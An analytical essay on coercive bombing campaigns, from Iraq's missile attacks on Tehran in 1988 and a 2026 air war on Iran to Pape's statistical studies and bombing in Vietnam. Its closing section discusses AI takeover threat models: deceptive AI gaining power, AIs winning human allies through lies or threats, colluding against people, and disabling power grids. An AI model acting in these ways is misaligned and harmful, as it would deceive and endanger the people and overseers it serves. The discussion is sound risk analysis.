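Iraq invaded Iran in 1980. By 1982 Iran had recovered most of its territory but fought on, hoping to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The two countries attacked each other's cities in several rounds, known as the War of the Cities. In March 1985 Iran fired its first Scud ballistic missiles, bought from Libya. They could reach Baghdad, but Iraq's own Scuds could not reach Tehran until Iraqi engineers built a longer-range version, partly by making the warhead lighter.

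Between 29 February and 20 April 1988, Iraq fired about 190 of these missiles at Iranian cities, mostly at Tehran. They killed roughly 2,000 people, or about ten per missile, compared with two or three for each V-2 that reached England. At least a quarter of Tehran's residents are thought to have left. Iraq had used poison gas to kill thousands of Kurds at Halabja on 16 March, and many residents feared that the next missiles would carry it, but Iraq never fired a chemical missile at Tehran.

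The missile attacks ended three months before Iran gave way. In those months Iraq recaptured the Faw peninsula, which Iran had held for two years, and then drove the Iranians from most of the other ground they had taken. On 18 July Iran accepted a UN ceasefire resolution that left Saddam in power. Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, compared the decision to drinking poison.

Khomeini gave his reasons for accepting the ceasefire in a secret letter to officials, which former president Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani published in 2006. He cited the recent defeats, Iraq's chemical weapons, an empty treasury and declining enthusiasm for going to the front. Mohsen Rezaei, who commanded the Revolutionary Guards, had told him that Iran could not expect to win for another five years, and then only with far more tanks and aircraft. Rafsanjani had pressed for the ceasefire and had an interest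 in showing that the generals had asked for the impossible, but the letter fits the dates well.

The US Navy added to the pressure. It had been escorting Kuwaiti tankers through the Gulf since 1987, and it sank or crippled several Iranian warships on 18 April 1988. On 3 July an American cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The Americans called it a mistake, but Iranian leaders could reasonably fear that the United States was about to enter the war.

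Denial therefore explains the ceasefire better than the missiles do. The missiles probably deepened the war-weariness that Khomeini mentioned, and the fear of gas made them more frightening than their death toll suggests. Iran also gave up an ambition rather than its own land or government.

### The Twelve-Day War

Iran had begun its own missile programme to deter attacks like these. In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear and missile sites and killed many of its senior commanders, and Iran fired about 550 ballistic missiles at Israel in response. On 22 June American bombers dropped 14 of their heaviest conventional bombs on Iran's nuclear sites, and a ceasefire followed two days later.

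*La fureur tombée du ciel* (Noël and Tenenbaum, 2026), a study for the French research institute Ifri, cites a Pentagon estimate that the strikes set the nuclear programme back by one to two years. The strikes achieved this mostly by brute force. But finding out what had happened to Iran's 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium required Iran's cooperation, and Iran kept inspectors out of the bombed sites. It also did not agree to stop enriching uranium.

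### Killing the leaders

In February 2026 the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, presented a more ambitious plan to President Trump. They proposed to kill Iran's leaders, destroy its missiles, set off a popular uprising and so replace the regime. Senior American officials thought the last two steps implausible. But Iran looked weak. Earlier attacks had damaged its air defences, Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon, and in January Iranian security forces had killed thousands of protesters.

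On 28 February Israel struck three meetings in Tehran, killing about 40 senior officials within 40 seconds, including the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Trump told Iranians to take over their government once the bombing ended. In the following days Israeli aircraft hit the headquarters of the Revolutionary Guards and the Basij militia, which had suppressed the protests.

The Iranian state kept functioning. When Trump demanded "unconditional surrender" on 6 March, senior clerics were still choosing Khamenei's successor. They picked his son Mojtaba soon afterwards. Just Security's *Strategic Attack on Iran* describes Mojtaba as at least as hardline as his father and suggests that the war may have strengthened the Revolutionary Guards.

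Iran had been preparing for this kind of attack since 2005, after studying the fall of Saddam. Under what it calls "mosaic defence", the Guards have 31 provincial corps, each with its own supplies, intelligence and militia. Their commanders have orders in advance, and each sensitive post has three to seven designated successors. Noël and Tenenbaum trace part of this thinking to the war with Iraq, in which Iran learned to disperse its forces and prepare for a long fight.

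Decentralisation also made the forces harder to control. In the first days of March, Iranian drones hit ports in Oman, a neighbour that often mediated for Iran. The foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said this had not been Tehran's choice and that units were acting on general instructions. The attacks continued after he spoke. A government whose units act this independently may struggle to enforce a ceasefire.

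No uprising followed. People had seen what happened to the protesters in January, they had few weapons, and bombs were falling. Reza Pahlavi, the exiled son of the last shah, told his supporters to stay at home until he gave a signal. Chatham House's *The wishful thinking behind the war with Iran* (2026) adds that a foreign attack let the government present itself as the defender of the nation. These explanations are hard to separate, but Iranians had protested in huge numbers only weeks before the bombing, so a lack of discontent does not explain why they did not revolt. Iraqis did not revolt during the 1991 air campaign either, only after it had ended.

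By 2 April Trump was saying that regime change had never been the goal but had happened anyway because the original leaders were dead.

### Why Venezuela's government cooperated

Trump often compared Iran with Venezuela. After American special forces seized President Nicolás Maduro in January 2026 and flew him to the United States, his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over and cooperated with Washington.

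According to Just Security, American air force doctrine holds that attacks on leaders work best when the leaders are hard to replace. Venezuela does not fit this well, because Maduro had a ready replacement and the United States benefited from that. The raid changed who made the decisions but left in place a government that could carry them out. The opening strikes on Iran killed some of the people Washington had considered as possible partners, as Trump acknowledged.

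The two successors also faced different choices. Rodríguez could keep her office by cooperating, whereas the Israeli defence minister announced that Iran's next supreme leader would be a target for assassination before the clerics had chosen anyone. This was the opposite of the assurance Schelling thought coercion requires. Just Security similarly argues that killing Khamenei on the first night used up the campaign's greatest leverage before any bargaining had begun and signalled to the survivors that the regime itself was at stake.

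Iran could also hurt its attackers in ways that Venezuela could not. With only two cases, nobody can say how much each difference mattered. Rodríguez's private reasons are unclear, and she might have cooperated for less.

### The threat to the power stations

The air campaign lasted 40 days and hit about 24,000 targets. As it went on, the Americans and Israelis shifted their attacks from leaders and missile launchers to steelworks, bridges, railways and petrochemical plants. On 18 March Israel bombed South Pars, the gas field that supplies 70 percent of Iran's gas, and interrupted 12 percent of production. Trump then asked for attacks on energy to stop, probably because he feared that Iran would retaliate against the Gulf states' oil and gas industries.

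Trump himself nevertheless threatened on 21 March and again on 25 March to attack Iran's power stations, oil wells and desalination plants unless it reopened the Strait of Hormuz, which it had closed to most foreign shipping. He extended the deadline several times. On 7 April he warned that "a whole civilization will die tonight", and within hours both sides accepted a two-week ceasefire. Noël and Tenenbaum, whose account ends there, report that he never carried out the threat to the power stations.

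The timing suggests that the threat may have hastened the ceasefire, but it achieved little else. Iran agreed to reopen the strait but stopped traffic again within a day, citing Israeli attacks on Lebanon. Trump had also moved a long way from demanding unconditional surrender, since he accepted Iran's ten-point proposal, which included reparations and an end to sanctions, as a basis for talks. The case provides little evidence of what a long blackout would have done to Iran.

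### Closing the strait

The Strait of Hormuz, between Iran and Oman, normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil. Iran used infrastructure coercion of its own by closing the strait. This raised fuel prices for people thousands of miles away and put pressure on Washington through American voters, the Gulf states and governments in Europe and Asia. Oil cost about $70 a barrel before the war, and a month after the April ceasefire it was still well above $100.

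By 8 April the Americans and Israelis had destroyed about 150 Iranian naval vessels, including all of Iran's submarines, but the strait was still closed. Iran had laid mines, and it could attack tankers from the shore with missiles and cheap drones. It did not have to sink many ships to stop traffic, because insurers would no longer cover the voyage at an acceptable price.

Maximilian Bremer, a retired US Air Force colonel, and the political scientist Kelly Grieco argue in Breaking Defense's *Iran was the most successful failure in US airpower history* (2026) that the United States won a war of destruction but lost a more important war of disruption. Iranian missiles and drones had pushed American carriers and tankers too far back to guard a waterway that a drone can reach in minutes. They also claim that people tolerate acute devastation better than chronic inconvenience, which is doubtful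 as a general rule because Ukrainians have put up with both in winter. Their other explanation, that Iran's rulers were fighting to survive while the United States had less at stake, is better.

In November Trump's Republican Party lost control of Congress by a wide margin, and many observers partly blamed the war and the higher prices it caused. Dmitry Suslov, a Moscow foreign-policy analyst quoted in the Russian magazine *Expert*, thinks the result made it difficult for Trump to resume large-scale strikes. But it did not make him accept Iran's terms. The closure seems to have worked better at deterring new American attacks than at forcing American concessions.

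The closure also became less effective. IBTimes UK's *'Nobody Else Can Export Oil Either'* reports that Gulf producers exported about 13 million barrels of oil a day in November, roughly 80 percent of the pre-war level. About two-thirds of this oil passed through the strait in American-protected convoys. The rest, more than 4 million barrels a day, presumably left mostly by pipelines and ports outside the strait. Yet total shipping through Hormuz was still about 65 percent below normal in mid-November, according to the Bulgarian newspaper *Standart*. As Olson would have expected, exporters used the few protected voyages for the most valuable cargo.

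### Two blockades

Talks in Islamabad failed in April, and on the 13th the United States began a naval blockade of Iran's ports. Each country was now restricting the other's trade and waiting for it to give in. On 17 June their presidents signed a memorandum that lifted both blockades and gave them 60 days to settle their remaining disputes, including the one over the nuclear programme.

The agreement left open who would control the strait. Iran wanted ships to use a route that it supervised, and on 8 July the truce collapsed after Iranian attacks on merchant vessels. American bombing resumed, and so did the blockade, on 13 July. Iranian authorities counted attacks on 95 locations in the coastal province of Hormozgan over ten days that month. *US and Iran seek Hormuz compromise as Trump keeps military option open* (Eichner and Ben Ari, 2026) describes Omani and Qatari attempts at mediation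 in late July, when Iran was still insisting on its own route.

In August Washington seemed ready to let Iran and Oman manage the Strait of Hormuz, hoping that Tehran would eventually yield on its nuclear programme, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran-Oman deal over Hormuz takes shape as war-weary US looks on* (2026). That would have been a large concession, because Iran had no such role before the war. But by the end of the month Trump had returned to economic pressure.

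American aircraft struck again around the beginning of September, and Trump once more called on Iranians to rise up, but they did not. In mid-September Iran dismissed talks and tied the reopening of the strait to its own demands, as The National's *Iran dismisses US talks as Strait of Hormuz crisis deepens* (2026) reports. Nine days later negotiators in New York were discussing a phased deal for Iran to reopen the strait and the United States to lift its blockade, according to people close to the talks cited in The Straits Times' *US and Iran discuss phased deal to reopen Hormuz* (2026). The two sides did not reach an agreement, and they exchanged limited strikes through October and November.

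| Stage | What Iran conceded | What its opponents conceded |
|---|---|---|
| Ceasefire of June 2025 | Stopped firing | Stopped bombing |
| Ceasefire of 8 April 2026 | Stopped firing and promised to reopen the strait | Stopped bombing Iran and took its proposal as a basis for talks |
| Memorandum of 17 June | Lifted its blockade of the strait | The United States lifted its blockade of Iran's ports |
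| Talks from August to November | Offered to reopen the strait if Washington acted first | The United States considered Iranian and Omani management of the strait |
| Early December | Nothing new | Nothing new |

On 1 December Trump said that he no longer wanted any agreement and that the blockade would last as long as necessary. The same day Iran's chief negotiator, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, threatened to stop all oil exports from the Gulf unless the blockade ended. Rezaei, the commander whose gloomy report Khomeini had cited in 1988, was now secretary of Iran's national security council. He told CNN that Iran was already finding ways round the blockade. Qatar was still passing messages between the two sides, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026).

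### Military results and bargaining leverage

The campaign's defenders have a good case on its military results. Noël and Tenenbaum judge that it largely destroyed Iran's navy and partly achieved its aims against the missile and nuclear programmes. In late March experts thought Iran had probably stopped making short- and medium-range missiles until it could rebuild the factories. But Iranian crews used bulldozers to reopen the entrances to underground missile bases within hours of the entrances being bombed, and Chatham House points out that in July Iran was still hitting countries that host American bases. Both assessments can be right, since a country can fire stockpiled missiles long after its factories have closed.

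The claim that the war gave Washington bargaining leverage is also reasonable, though more of that leverage came from the blockade than from the bombing. Consumer prices in Iran were 88.7 percent higher in October than a year earlier, and food prices had more than doubled. Every recent Iranian offer has asked for an end to the blockade, which suggests that it is hurting Iran. Iran has also shortened its proposed timetable for reopening the strait from seven days to two, although it still expects the United States to move first.

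So far this leverage has not produced the concessions Washington wants. American intelligence had reportedly estimated that Iran could endure a blockade for at least 90 to 120 days. By 1 December the current one had lasted 141 days. In July Chatham House found Iran's position on enrichment, missiles and allied militias largely unchanged from before the war, but Iran had added control of the strait to its demands. The blockade could still succeed later, because economic pressure usually works slowly.

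Pape had expected the failure to overthrow the regime. A week into the war, he said in CBS News' *Airstrikes alone unlikely to result in regime change in Iran, expert warns* that states had tried to topple governments with air power alone for over a century and that "it has never worked". He also predicted a more hardline leader and a long war. However, his claim rests on less evidence than it suggests. Noël and Tenenbaum consider this the first attempt since 1945 to bring down a major regional government with air power alone. In Afghanistan, Iraq and Libya, aircraft supported troops or rebels on the ground.

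The lack of a ground army is also the clearest military difference from 1988. Iraq's offensives had convinced Iran's commanders that they could not win, but American bombing in 2026 did not convince them that they could no longer keep the strait dangerous. Politically, Iraq was by 1988 offering a peace that the Islamic Republic could survive. Khomeini's survival also mattered, because he had the authority to accept that peace and make the Revolutionary Guards stop fighting. American doctrine recognises the need for such a leader, and Just Security notes that US forces have often spared enemy leaders so that someone could make peace.

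## What separates success from failure: statistics and outside help

Political scientists have searched a century of bombing campaigns for contrasts like the one between Iran in 1988 and Iran in 2026. Their counts suggest that military defeat influences governments more than civilian suffering does. But the counts cover only a few dozen cases and don't isolate the effect of foreign help.

### Pape's forty cases

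Pape listed 33 disputes between 1917 and 1991 in which one side used or threatened strategic bombing to win a concession. He divided some of the longer disputes into stages, which gave him 40 cases. He left out disputes in which the target had little to lose by complying, such as Britain's 1934 bombing of Quteibi tribesmen in Aden to make them pay a fine of 500 dollars and hand over some caravan raiders.

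He rated each target's civilian and military vulnerability. Civilian vulnerability was medium if large parts of the population had to evacuate or change their daily lives, high if at least 1 percent might die despite every precaution, and very high if at least 5 percent might. Military vulnerability depended on whether leaders expected to take or hold the disputed territory. It was medium if extra measures, such as further mobilisation, could still reduce the danger. It was high if no measures could ensure success but the target could still inflict heavy losses, and very high if defeat was almost certain.

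The table shows how often targets conceded:

| Civilian vulnerability | Military vulnerability high or very high | Military vulnerability low or medium | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| High or very high | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 8 of 16 (50%) |
| Low or medium | 8 of 9 | 0 of 15 | 8 of 24 (33%) |
| All cases | 14 of 17 (82%) | 2 of 23 (9%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |

Pape treats four of the successes as nuclear coercion: Japan in August 1945, Korea in 1953, Suez in 1956 and Cuba in 1962. Without them, the success rate is one in three whether civilian vulnerability is high or low, and every target that conceded had high military vulnerability.

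The most informative cases are those in which the two ratings differ. Eight of the nine targets with high military but low civilian vulnerability gave in. None of the six non-nuclear targets with high civilian but low military vulnerability did. Italy attacked one of these six, Ethiopia, with poison gas at least 18 times. About 2 percent of Ethiopians died, but the country did not submit before Italy defeated it in 1936.

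Pape's theory predicts that a target will concede when its military vulnerability is high. It was right in 37 of the 40 cases, whereas always predicting failure would have been right in 24. The three errors were the Spanish Republic in 1939, Britain and France over Poland in 1939, and Germany in 1945, all of which refused to concede when the theory predicted they would.

### How much depends on the ratings

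Pape calculates that his theory would have to be wrong in more than ten further cases before the result lost statistical significance. Scattered mistakes are therefore unlikely to overturn the result, but a consistent bias in judging doubtful cases could. Pape knew how each war had ended when he rated what its leaders had expected, and records of their expectations are often thin. For example, he found no evidence of how the Ethiopian emperor judged his military prospects, so he relied on the views of a foreign-affairs adviser who still believed, weeks before the last Italian offensives, that the coming rains would favour Ethiopia.

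Some of the outcomes are debatable too. Pape counts Poland in 1939 as a success for Germany, although the Polish government went into exile and never surrendered. He also counts the British bombing of Somali rebels in 1920 as a success, but this looks more like brute force than coercion, since a dozen aircraft destroyed the rebels' fort and they fled into Ethiopia.

Changing the doubtful ratings would not always hurt Pape's theory, which requires high military vulnerability for success. If the Soviet threat over Suez was a bluff that achieved nothing, as Downes and Glaser think, the change removes an exception to the theory, because Suez was rated a success without high vulnerability. Korea would be a bigger problem for him if nobody delivered a nuclear warning in 1953, because China and North Korea would then have made a conventional settlement without that vulnerability.

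### The argument over separate strategies

Several critics thought Pape had been unfair to strategic bombing, and *‘Bombing to Win’ at 25* (Venable and Lukasik, 2021) summarises their objections. In 1997 Warden, who had devised the five rings, complained that Pape neglected decapitation, concentrated too much on armies in the field and forgot that many wars are about more than territory. The last point is a good one, because Pape's military scale measures control of territory. It is hard to apply to a dispute over terrorism, such as the one that led to the American raid on Libya in 1986, or to one over a nuclear programme.

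Barry Watts, another critic, argued that Pape gave too little weight to chance and confusion in war. If Watts is right, 37 correct predictions out of 40 is suspiciously good, which is another reason to worry about the ratings.

Venable and Lukasik, historians at the US Air Force's staff college, add that the strategies are hard to tell apart in practice. The American attacks on Iraq's electricity in 1991 had both military and civilian aims, and killing a general could count as either decapitation or denial. Byman and Waxman similarly argue that Pape gave strategic bombing too little credit for strengthening other kinds of pressure.

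Pape's table partly avoids this problem because he rated the target's situation rather than the attacker's strategy. But a government may expect defeat because of bombing, a ground offensive, a blockade or the loss of an ally, and Pape acknowledges that air power alone may not explain every outcome. The table is therefore decent evidence that governments concede when they expect to lose, but much weaker evidence that bombing armies is the best way to make them expect it.

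In his 2022 article, Pape accepts that Kosovo may be the one case in a century in which punishing civilians worked, but he still thinks Milošević gave in because he feared an invasion. He quotes Chernomyrdin, the Russian envoy, saying on 8 June 1999 that NATO had a plan for a ground operation. Milošević had accepted NATO's terms five days earlier, so the remark is poor evidence of what he feared when he accepted them. Pape also cites Afghanistan in 2001 and Iraq in 2003 as victories for air power combined with ground troops. Both wars ended in conquest, so neither victory would count as coercion by the test Pape used in 1996.

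### Fifty-three attempts

Horowitz and Reiter (2001), in *When Does Aerial Bombing Work?*, studied attempts at coercion from the air between 1917 and 1999. They counted 53 cases, of which 19 (36 percent) succeeded, according to The Dish's *How Effective Is Air Power?* (2013). They used a probit model, which estimates how each factor changes the probability of success while holding the other measured factors constant.

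Coercion was more likely to work when the target's military vulnerability was higher, but civilian vulnerability had no effect. The target's type of regime also made no difference, so there is no sign that democracies give in to bombing more readily than dictatorships. Success was less likely when the attacker demanded a change of leadership.

These results support Pape but do not independently confirm his findings, because the two studies cover mostly the same wars. With only 19 successes, "no effect" means that any effect was too small or inconsistent to detect.

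The result on leadership fits the contrast between Iran and Venezuela in 2026. But an attacker who wants to remove a ruler may also be less willing to bargain, so the demand may not be the only reason for failure.

### Bombed villages in South Vietnam

Comparisons between whole wars can't easily separate the effects of bombing from the reasons for it. Two studies of South Vietnam do this better by comparing thousands of hamlets within one war. The United States dropped about four times as many tons of bombs on the South, its ally, as on North Vietnam. It wanted to destroy the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents competing with the government for control of the countryside. Some leaflets also threatened villagers, telling them to leave or "die in suffering and horrible danger".

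Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas (2011), in *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War*, matched the locations of air strikes with repeated ratings of who controlled more than 10,000 hamlets. They found that bombing shifted control towards the Viet Cong over the following months. They argue that a villager can avoid an arrest aimed at insurgents by staying out of the insurgency, but cannot avoid a bomb that way. Joining therefore adds little danger, and may reduce it if the insurgents know how to protect themselves.

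The political scientist Jason Lyall had found the opposite in Chechnya, where Russian shelling of villages reduced later rebel attacks. Kocher and colleagues suggest that Chechen rebels were local men whom their neighbours could influence, while the Viet Cong belonged to a party hierarchy with outside support. The two studies also measured different things. An area may have few attacks because the insurgents have left, or because they control it so fully that they no longer need to attack.

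A serious problem with the Vietnamese result is that American commanders bombed places where the Viet Cong were already strong. Kocher and colleagues tried to correct for this in several ways, including using Viet Cong control in July and August 1969 to predict bombing in September. Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, object that earlier control probably affects later control directly, not only through bombing.

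Dell and Querubin found a better comparison in the way the Americans chose targets. A computer combined the answers to 169 questions about each hamlet into a security score between 1 and 5, then printed the score rounded to a whole number. Air planners used the printed score as one factor in allocating weekly strikes. A hamlet scoring 3.49 would have appeared as a 3 and one scoring 3.51 as a 4, although they were almost equally secure. Hamlets just below a rounding threshold were significantly more likely to be bombed, so the researchers could compare them with similar hamlets just above it.

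Moving from no bombing to the average amount had large effects:

| Outcome | Change in probability, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Viet Cong guerrilla squad in the village | +27 |
| Active Viet Cong political organisation | +25 |
| Viet Cong attack on local forces, officials or civilians | +9 |
| Local government collects taxes | −25 |
| Access to a primary school | −16 |
| Participation in non-communist organisations | −13 |

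Before the bombing, hamlets on either side of a threshold were similar. In a 1969 trial, when the computer produced scores but nobody sent them to the planners, the thresholds made no difference. Few people moved away, so the government's losses do not simply reflect empty villages. The results also suggest that bombing made further bombing more likely, because it worsened a hamlet's security and so lowered its next score.

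Dell and Querubin provide the best evidence of cause and effect in the literature on bombing, but they studied a narrower question than Pape did. They measured insurgent activity and local government, not the surrender of a state, and no hamlet could have ended the war. The villagers also had a rival authority nearby, unlike people bombed in Hamburg or Kyiv.

The trial records from Nazi Germany also suggest that bombing weakened support for the government. In both Germany and South Vietnam, people may have blamed a government that failed to protect them. But in South Vietnam the government's ally was doing the bombing, so resentment of the attacker is an equally good explanation.

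### Wars and threats outside the counts

In *The Essence of Coercive Air Power*, a primer for military strategists, Karl Mueller notes that coercion is harder to study because independent theorists developed the field. Even when researchers agree on definitions, they have few cases. In six of Pape's 16 successes, civilian and military vulnerability were both high, so researchers can't tell from these cases which mattered. Britain and France gave way over Czechoslovakia in 1938 believing both that bombing would devastate their cities and that they could not save the Czechs.

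The counts also give a few weeks of bombing the same weight as eight years of it, and they don't measure what the attacker spent. They may also underestimate how well punishment works, because they leave out threats that succeeded without any bombing, like the one to Denmark in 1940.

Pape's cases end in 1991 and Horowitz and Reiter's in 1999, so neither study includes Ukraine, Gaza or the 2026 war on Iran. Ukraine would probably rate as medium on both of Pape's scales, because its people have had to reorganise their lives and its army can still hold most of the front. His theory would then predict that Russia fails, as it has so far. In Gaza, Israeli attacks after October 2023 killed more than 1 percent of the population by the local health ministry's count, which is high on Pape's civilian scale. But Israeli troops were also occupying much of the territory, so coercion is hard to separate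 from brute force.

Adding all three as failures would only lower Pape's overall success rate from 40 to 37 percent. The bigger problem with leaving them out is that the weapons have changed. Few earlier attackers could hit the same substations week after week with cheap drones, so we can't learn from old cases how well that works.

### Patrons and sanctuary

Neither study tests outside help as a separate cause, but it appears indirectly in Pape's ratings. He raised his rating of the Spanish Republic's military vulnerability to high after October 1938, partly because the Munich agreement had ended its hope of British or French aid. The table may therefore show a target as militarily strong without showing that its strength came from another state's supplies.

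| Target | Supplies from abroad | Accepted the attacker's main demands? | Could it still fight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1940–41 | American goods, at first mostly for cash | No | Yes |
| China, 1937–45 | Soviet and later American aid | No | Yes |
| North Vietnam, 1965–68 | Soviet and Chinese aid | No | Yes |
| Afghan rebels, 1979–88 | Arms through Pakistan | No | Yes |
| Ukraine, since 2022 | Western arms, money and equipment | Not by December 2026 | Yes |
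| Ethiopia, 1936 | Very little | No | Until Italy defeated its armies |
| Germany, 1942–45 | No major patron | Only after defeat | Not by May 1945 |
| Japan, 1944–45 | None | In August 1945 | Yes, but much weakened |
| Iraq, 1991 | None during the war | Offered to leave Kuwait after five weeks | Only partly |
| Serbia, 1999 | Russian diplomatic support, later withdrawn | Yes | Yes |

All five targets that received substantial outside supplies held out, but some of this pattern probably arises because resistance attracts aid. Patrons prefer to help countries that look likely to survive, and may wait to see whether they do. Western governments, for example, sent Ukraine much heavier weapons after its army had held Kyiv in the spring of 2022.

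The three main cases of outside help also differ in timing. The Lend-Lease Act, which let the United States supply Britain without immediate payment, became law only in March 1941, two months before the Blitz ended. Britain and its empire eventually received about $31 billion worth of goods. Those deliveries came too late to explain why the British refused to make peace in September 1940, though the hope of American help may have contributed.

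North Vietnam's patrons helped it throughout Rolling Thunder. Chinese troops repaired railways and manned anti-aircraft guns. By Chinese accounts, about 320,000 of them served there between 1965 and 1969, though far fewer were present at any one time. The Americans would not attack the territory where North Vietnam's weapons were made or, for most of the war, its main port.

Foreign governments allocated more than 250 billion euros in aid to Ukraine in the first three years after the 2022 invasion. They have also supplied transformers. The European grid can send Ukraine roughly 2 gigawatts of electricity, which would have covered a quarter to a third of the shortfall at peak demand during the worst attacks of early 2026.

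### The will to resist

Outside help does not explain why societies refuse to submit, because several refused without it. Ethiopia had no rescuer, and Germany fought on after its position had become hopeless. Pape attributes the Spanish Republic's continued resistance after the Munich Agreement to a general fear of reprisals and to the Communists' hatred of fascism.

The hope of outside help can still delay a decision to give in, as it did in Tokyo in 1945 and Belgrade in 1999. Losing that hope seems to matter most when surrender is bearable. It was not enough to bring about surrender in Spain, where the losing side expected reprisals.

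A patron may also push its client to concede, as Moscow did over Korea in 1953, Serbia did over Bosnia in 1995 and the United States did over Vietnam in 1973. In these cases the client's will to resist mattered less than its dependence on a patron whose will had weakened. But patrons sometimes withdraw because their client is already losing, so the attacker's success may partly explain their change of mind.

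An attacker can try to cut off outside help by coercing the patron. The Soviet Union put military pressure on Pakistan from 1979 to 1986 to stop it supporting the Afghan rebels, but failed. Pape rates Pakistan's vulnerability as low on both of his scales. Russia's nuclear threats to Ukraine's backers had a little more success.

### The capacity to continue

Outside help has a much clearer effect on whether a society can keep fighting. North Vietnam's patrons could replace weapons faster than American aircraft destroyed them, whereas Germany and Japan had to make nearly everything themselves and eventually ran short of fuel and equipment.

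Outside help also depends on supplies reaching the country. The United States was willing to supply China during the Second World War, but Japan controlled China's coast and much of the land route through Burma. The flow of American equipment increased only after Allied and Chinese forces reopened that route early in 1945. Ukraine is better placed because it has long land borders with countries that Russia has been unwilling to attack.

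Foreign donors can send money and equipment, but they cannot easily replace repair crews who know Ukraine's grid. Donor governments can also decide to end aid. The US Congress cut military aid to South Vietnam before the final invasion of 1975, while North Vietnam's foreign backers continued to support it.

How much outside help a target needs depends on how it fights. The guerrilla war in South Vietnam needed far fewer supplies than the 1972 offensive. Iran could keep the Strait of Hormuz dangerous in 2026 even though no outside power had broken the American blockade. Ukraine, which has to defend both a long front and its cities, could not keep fighting on that scale without foreign weapons.

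## Would disabling infrastructure let an AI take over?

Ukraine and North Vietnam kept fighting partly because other countries replaced what the bombing destroyed. If an AI attacked every country at once, no outside country would be left to do this. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) includes a cyberattack that "cripples humanity's infrastructure" among the dangers people fear from a rogue AI. However, blackouts play little or no part in the best-known takeover scenarios.

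### What the scenarios describe

Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AIs no cleverer than people could win by numbers. He assumes that training the first human-level AI takes 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ a second. The computing power that trained it could then run a single copy for:

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years

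It could equally run 300 million copies for a year. These AIs would still need an "AI headquarters" where nobody could shut them down, because people could otherwise attack the few sites that hold most of the servers. Karnofsky expects them to get one through human allies, whom they might win over with money, lies, threats or sincere promises. From there they could build weapons, develop diseases, or hack so many systems that they could "disable or control most others' equipment". Disabling equipment is one of several options, and it is brute force rather than coercion because its purpose is to win a fight.

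In one ending of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, the US government gives a deceptive AI increasing power because it is useful and China is close behind. The AI covers the land with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. It never demands a surrender, and infrastructure keeps expanding until the attack.

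A survey response published in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* cites *AI 2027* and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) as accounts of a quick "rogue AI" disaster. According to the forum post *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, Yudkowsky's view of the danger depends largely on microscopic robots that copy themselves. An AI might order DNA from laboratories, use it to make the first robots, and kill everyone before anyone could react, without needing people's obedience or their power stations. The post also describes a scenario without such robots, in which an AI rules one country through human puppets, builds ordinary robots there and then attacks everyone else.

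Academic work is less specific. Chin (2025) observes in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* that arguments for a sudden takeover "typically do not spell out the concrete physical pathways", and treats cyberattacks on infrastructure as a separate risk.

| Scenario | What happens to infrastructure | Whose cooperation the AI needs |
|---|---|---|
| *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* | AIs may disable or seize other people's equipment | Some human allies, and perhaps leaders who give in to threats |
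| *AI 2027* | It grows under the AI's direction | Governments that trust the AI, until it has enough robots |
| Yudkowsky's microscopic robots | The AI builds its own | Laboratories that don't know what they are making |
| One country first, without microscopic robots | The AI builds robots in secret, then attacks other countries | Puppet rulers in one country |

In all four scenarios, people help the AI, at least at the start. None requires a whole society to give in because its power has gone out.

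### Four premises

A takeover by blackout therefore needs its own argument, with four premises:

1. The AI can disable infrastructure across most of the world and keep it disabled.
2. This makes people submit or leaves them unable to resist.
3. The AI survives the damage it causes.
4. The AI can hold its position afterwards.

An argument of this kind can fail at any step, even when each step sounds fairly plausible. If each of the four premises had an even chance of being true given the ones before it, all four would hold with a probability of 0.5⁴, or about 6 percent. The even odds are invented, and they may be too low for the later premises, since an AI that could black out the world would probably be good at other things too.

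### Keeping the power off

The coalition took down most of Iraq's grid within days in 1991, but Iraq was only one country of moderate size. GovAI thought the main obstacle to a much larger blackout was running enough attacks at once. The 300 million AI copies in Karnofsky's scenario would largely remove that obstacle, because thousands of them could study each power company.

An AI that helped to run a grid might not need to break in, because it could start with the same access as its human operators. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, expect that economic and strategic pressure will lead people to use AI systems for more and more critical work. They warn of a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems already have, or could get, enough access and permissions to cause a disaster once something goes wrong. They recommend giving each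 system only the permissions its task requires and preparing emergency plans.

Keeping the power off is harder than cutting it, because crews can close a hacked substation's switches by hand unless the attacker destroys equipment. Software can do that. The Stuxnet worm reportedly wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant around 2010, though Iran went on enriching uranium. Russia has not managed to keep Ukraine's power off with missiles and drones, and an AI with no weapons would have to do it with code. The AI would have a better chance if armed forces had already put it in charge of their drones, which Karnofsky considers possible.

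Defenders would have AI as well. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, complains that the AI 2027 scenario gives extraordinary powers to only one side. He is writing about biological weapons, but AI could also help engineers find intruders and restart a grid. The defenders' AIs would have to be loyal, though, and in the discussion thread *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo answers that people never learn how to make AIs loyal in the scenario's darker ending. Karnofsky thinks that a balance of power between AIs would not help if the AIs worked together against people.

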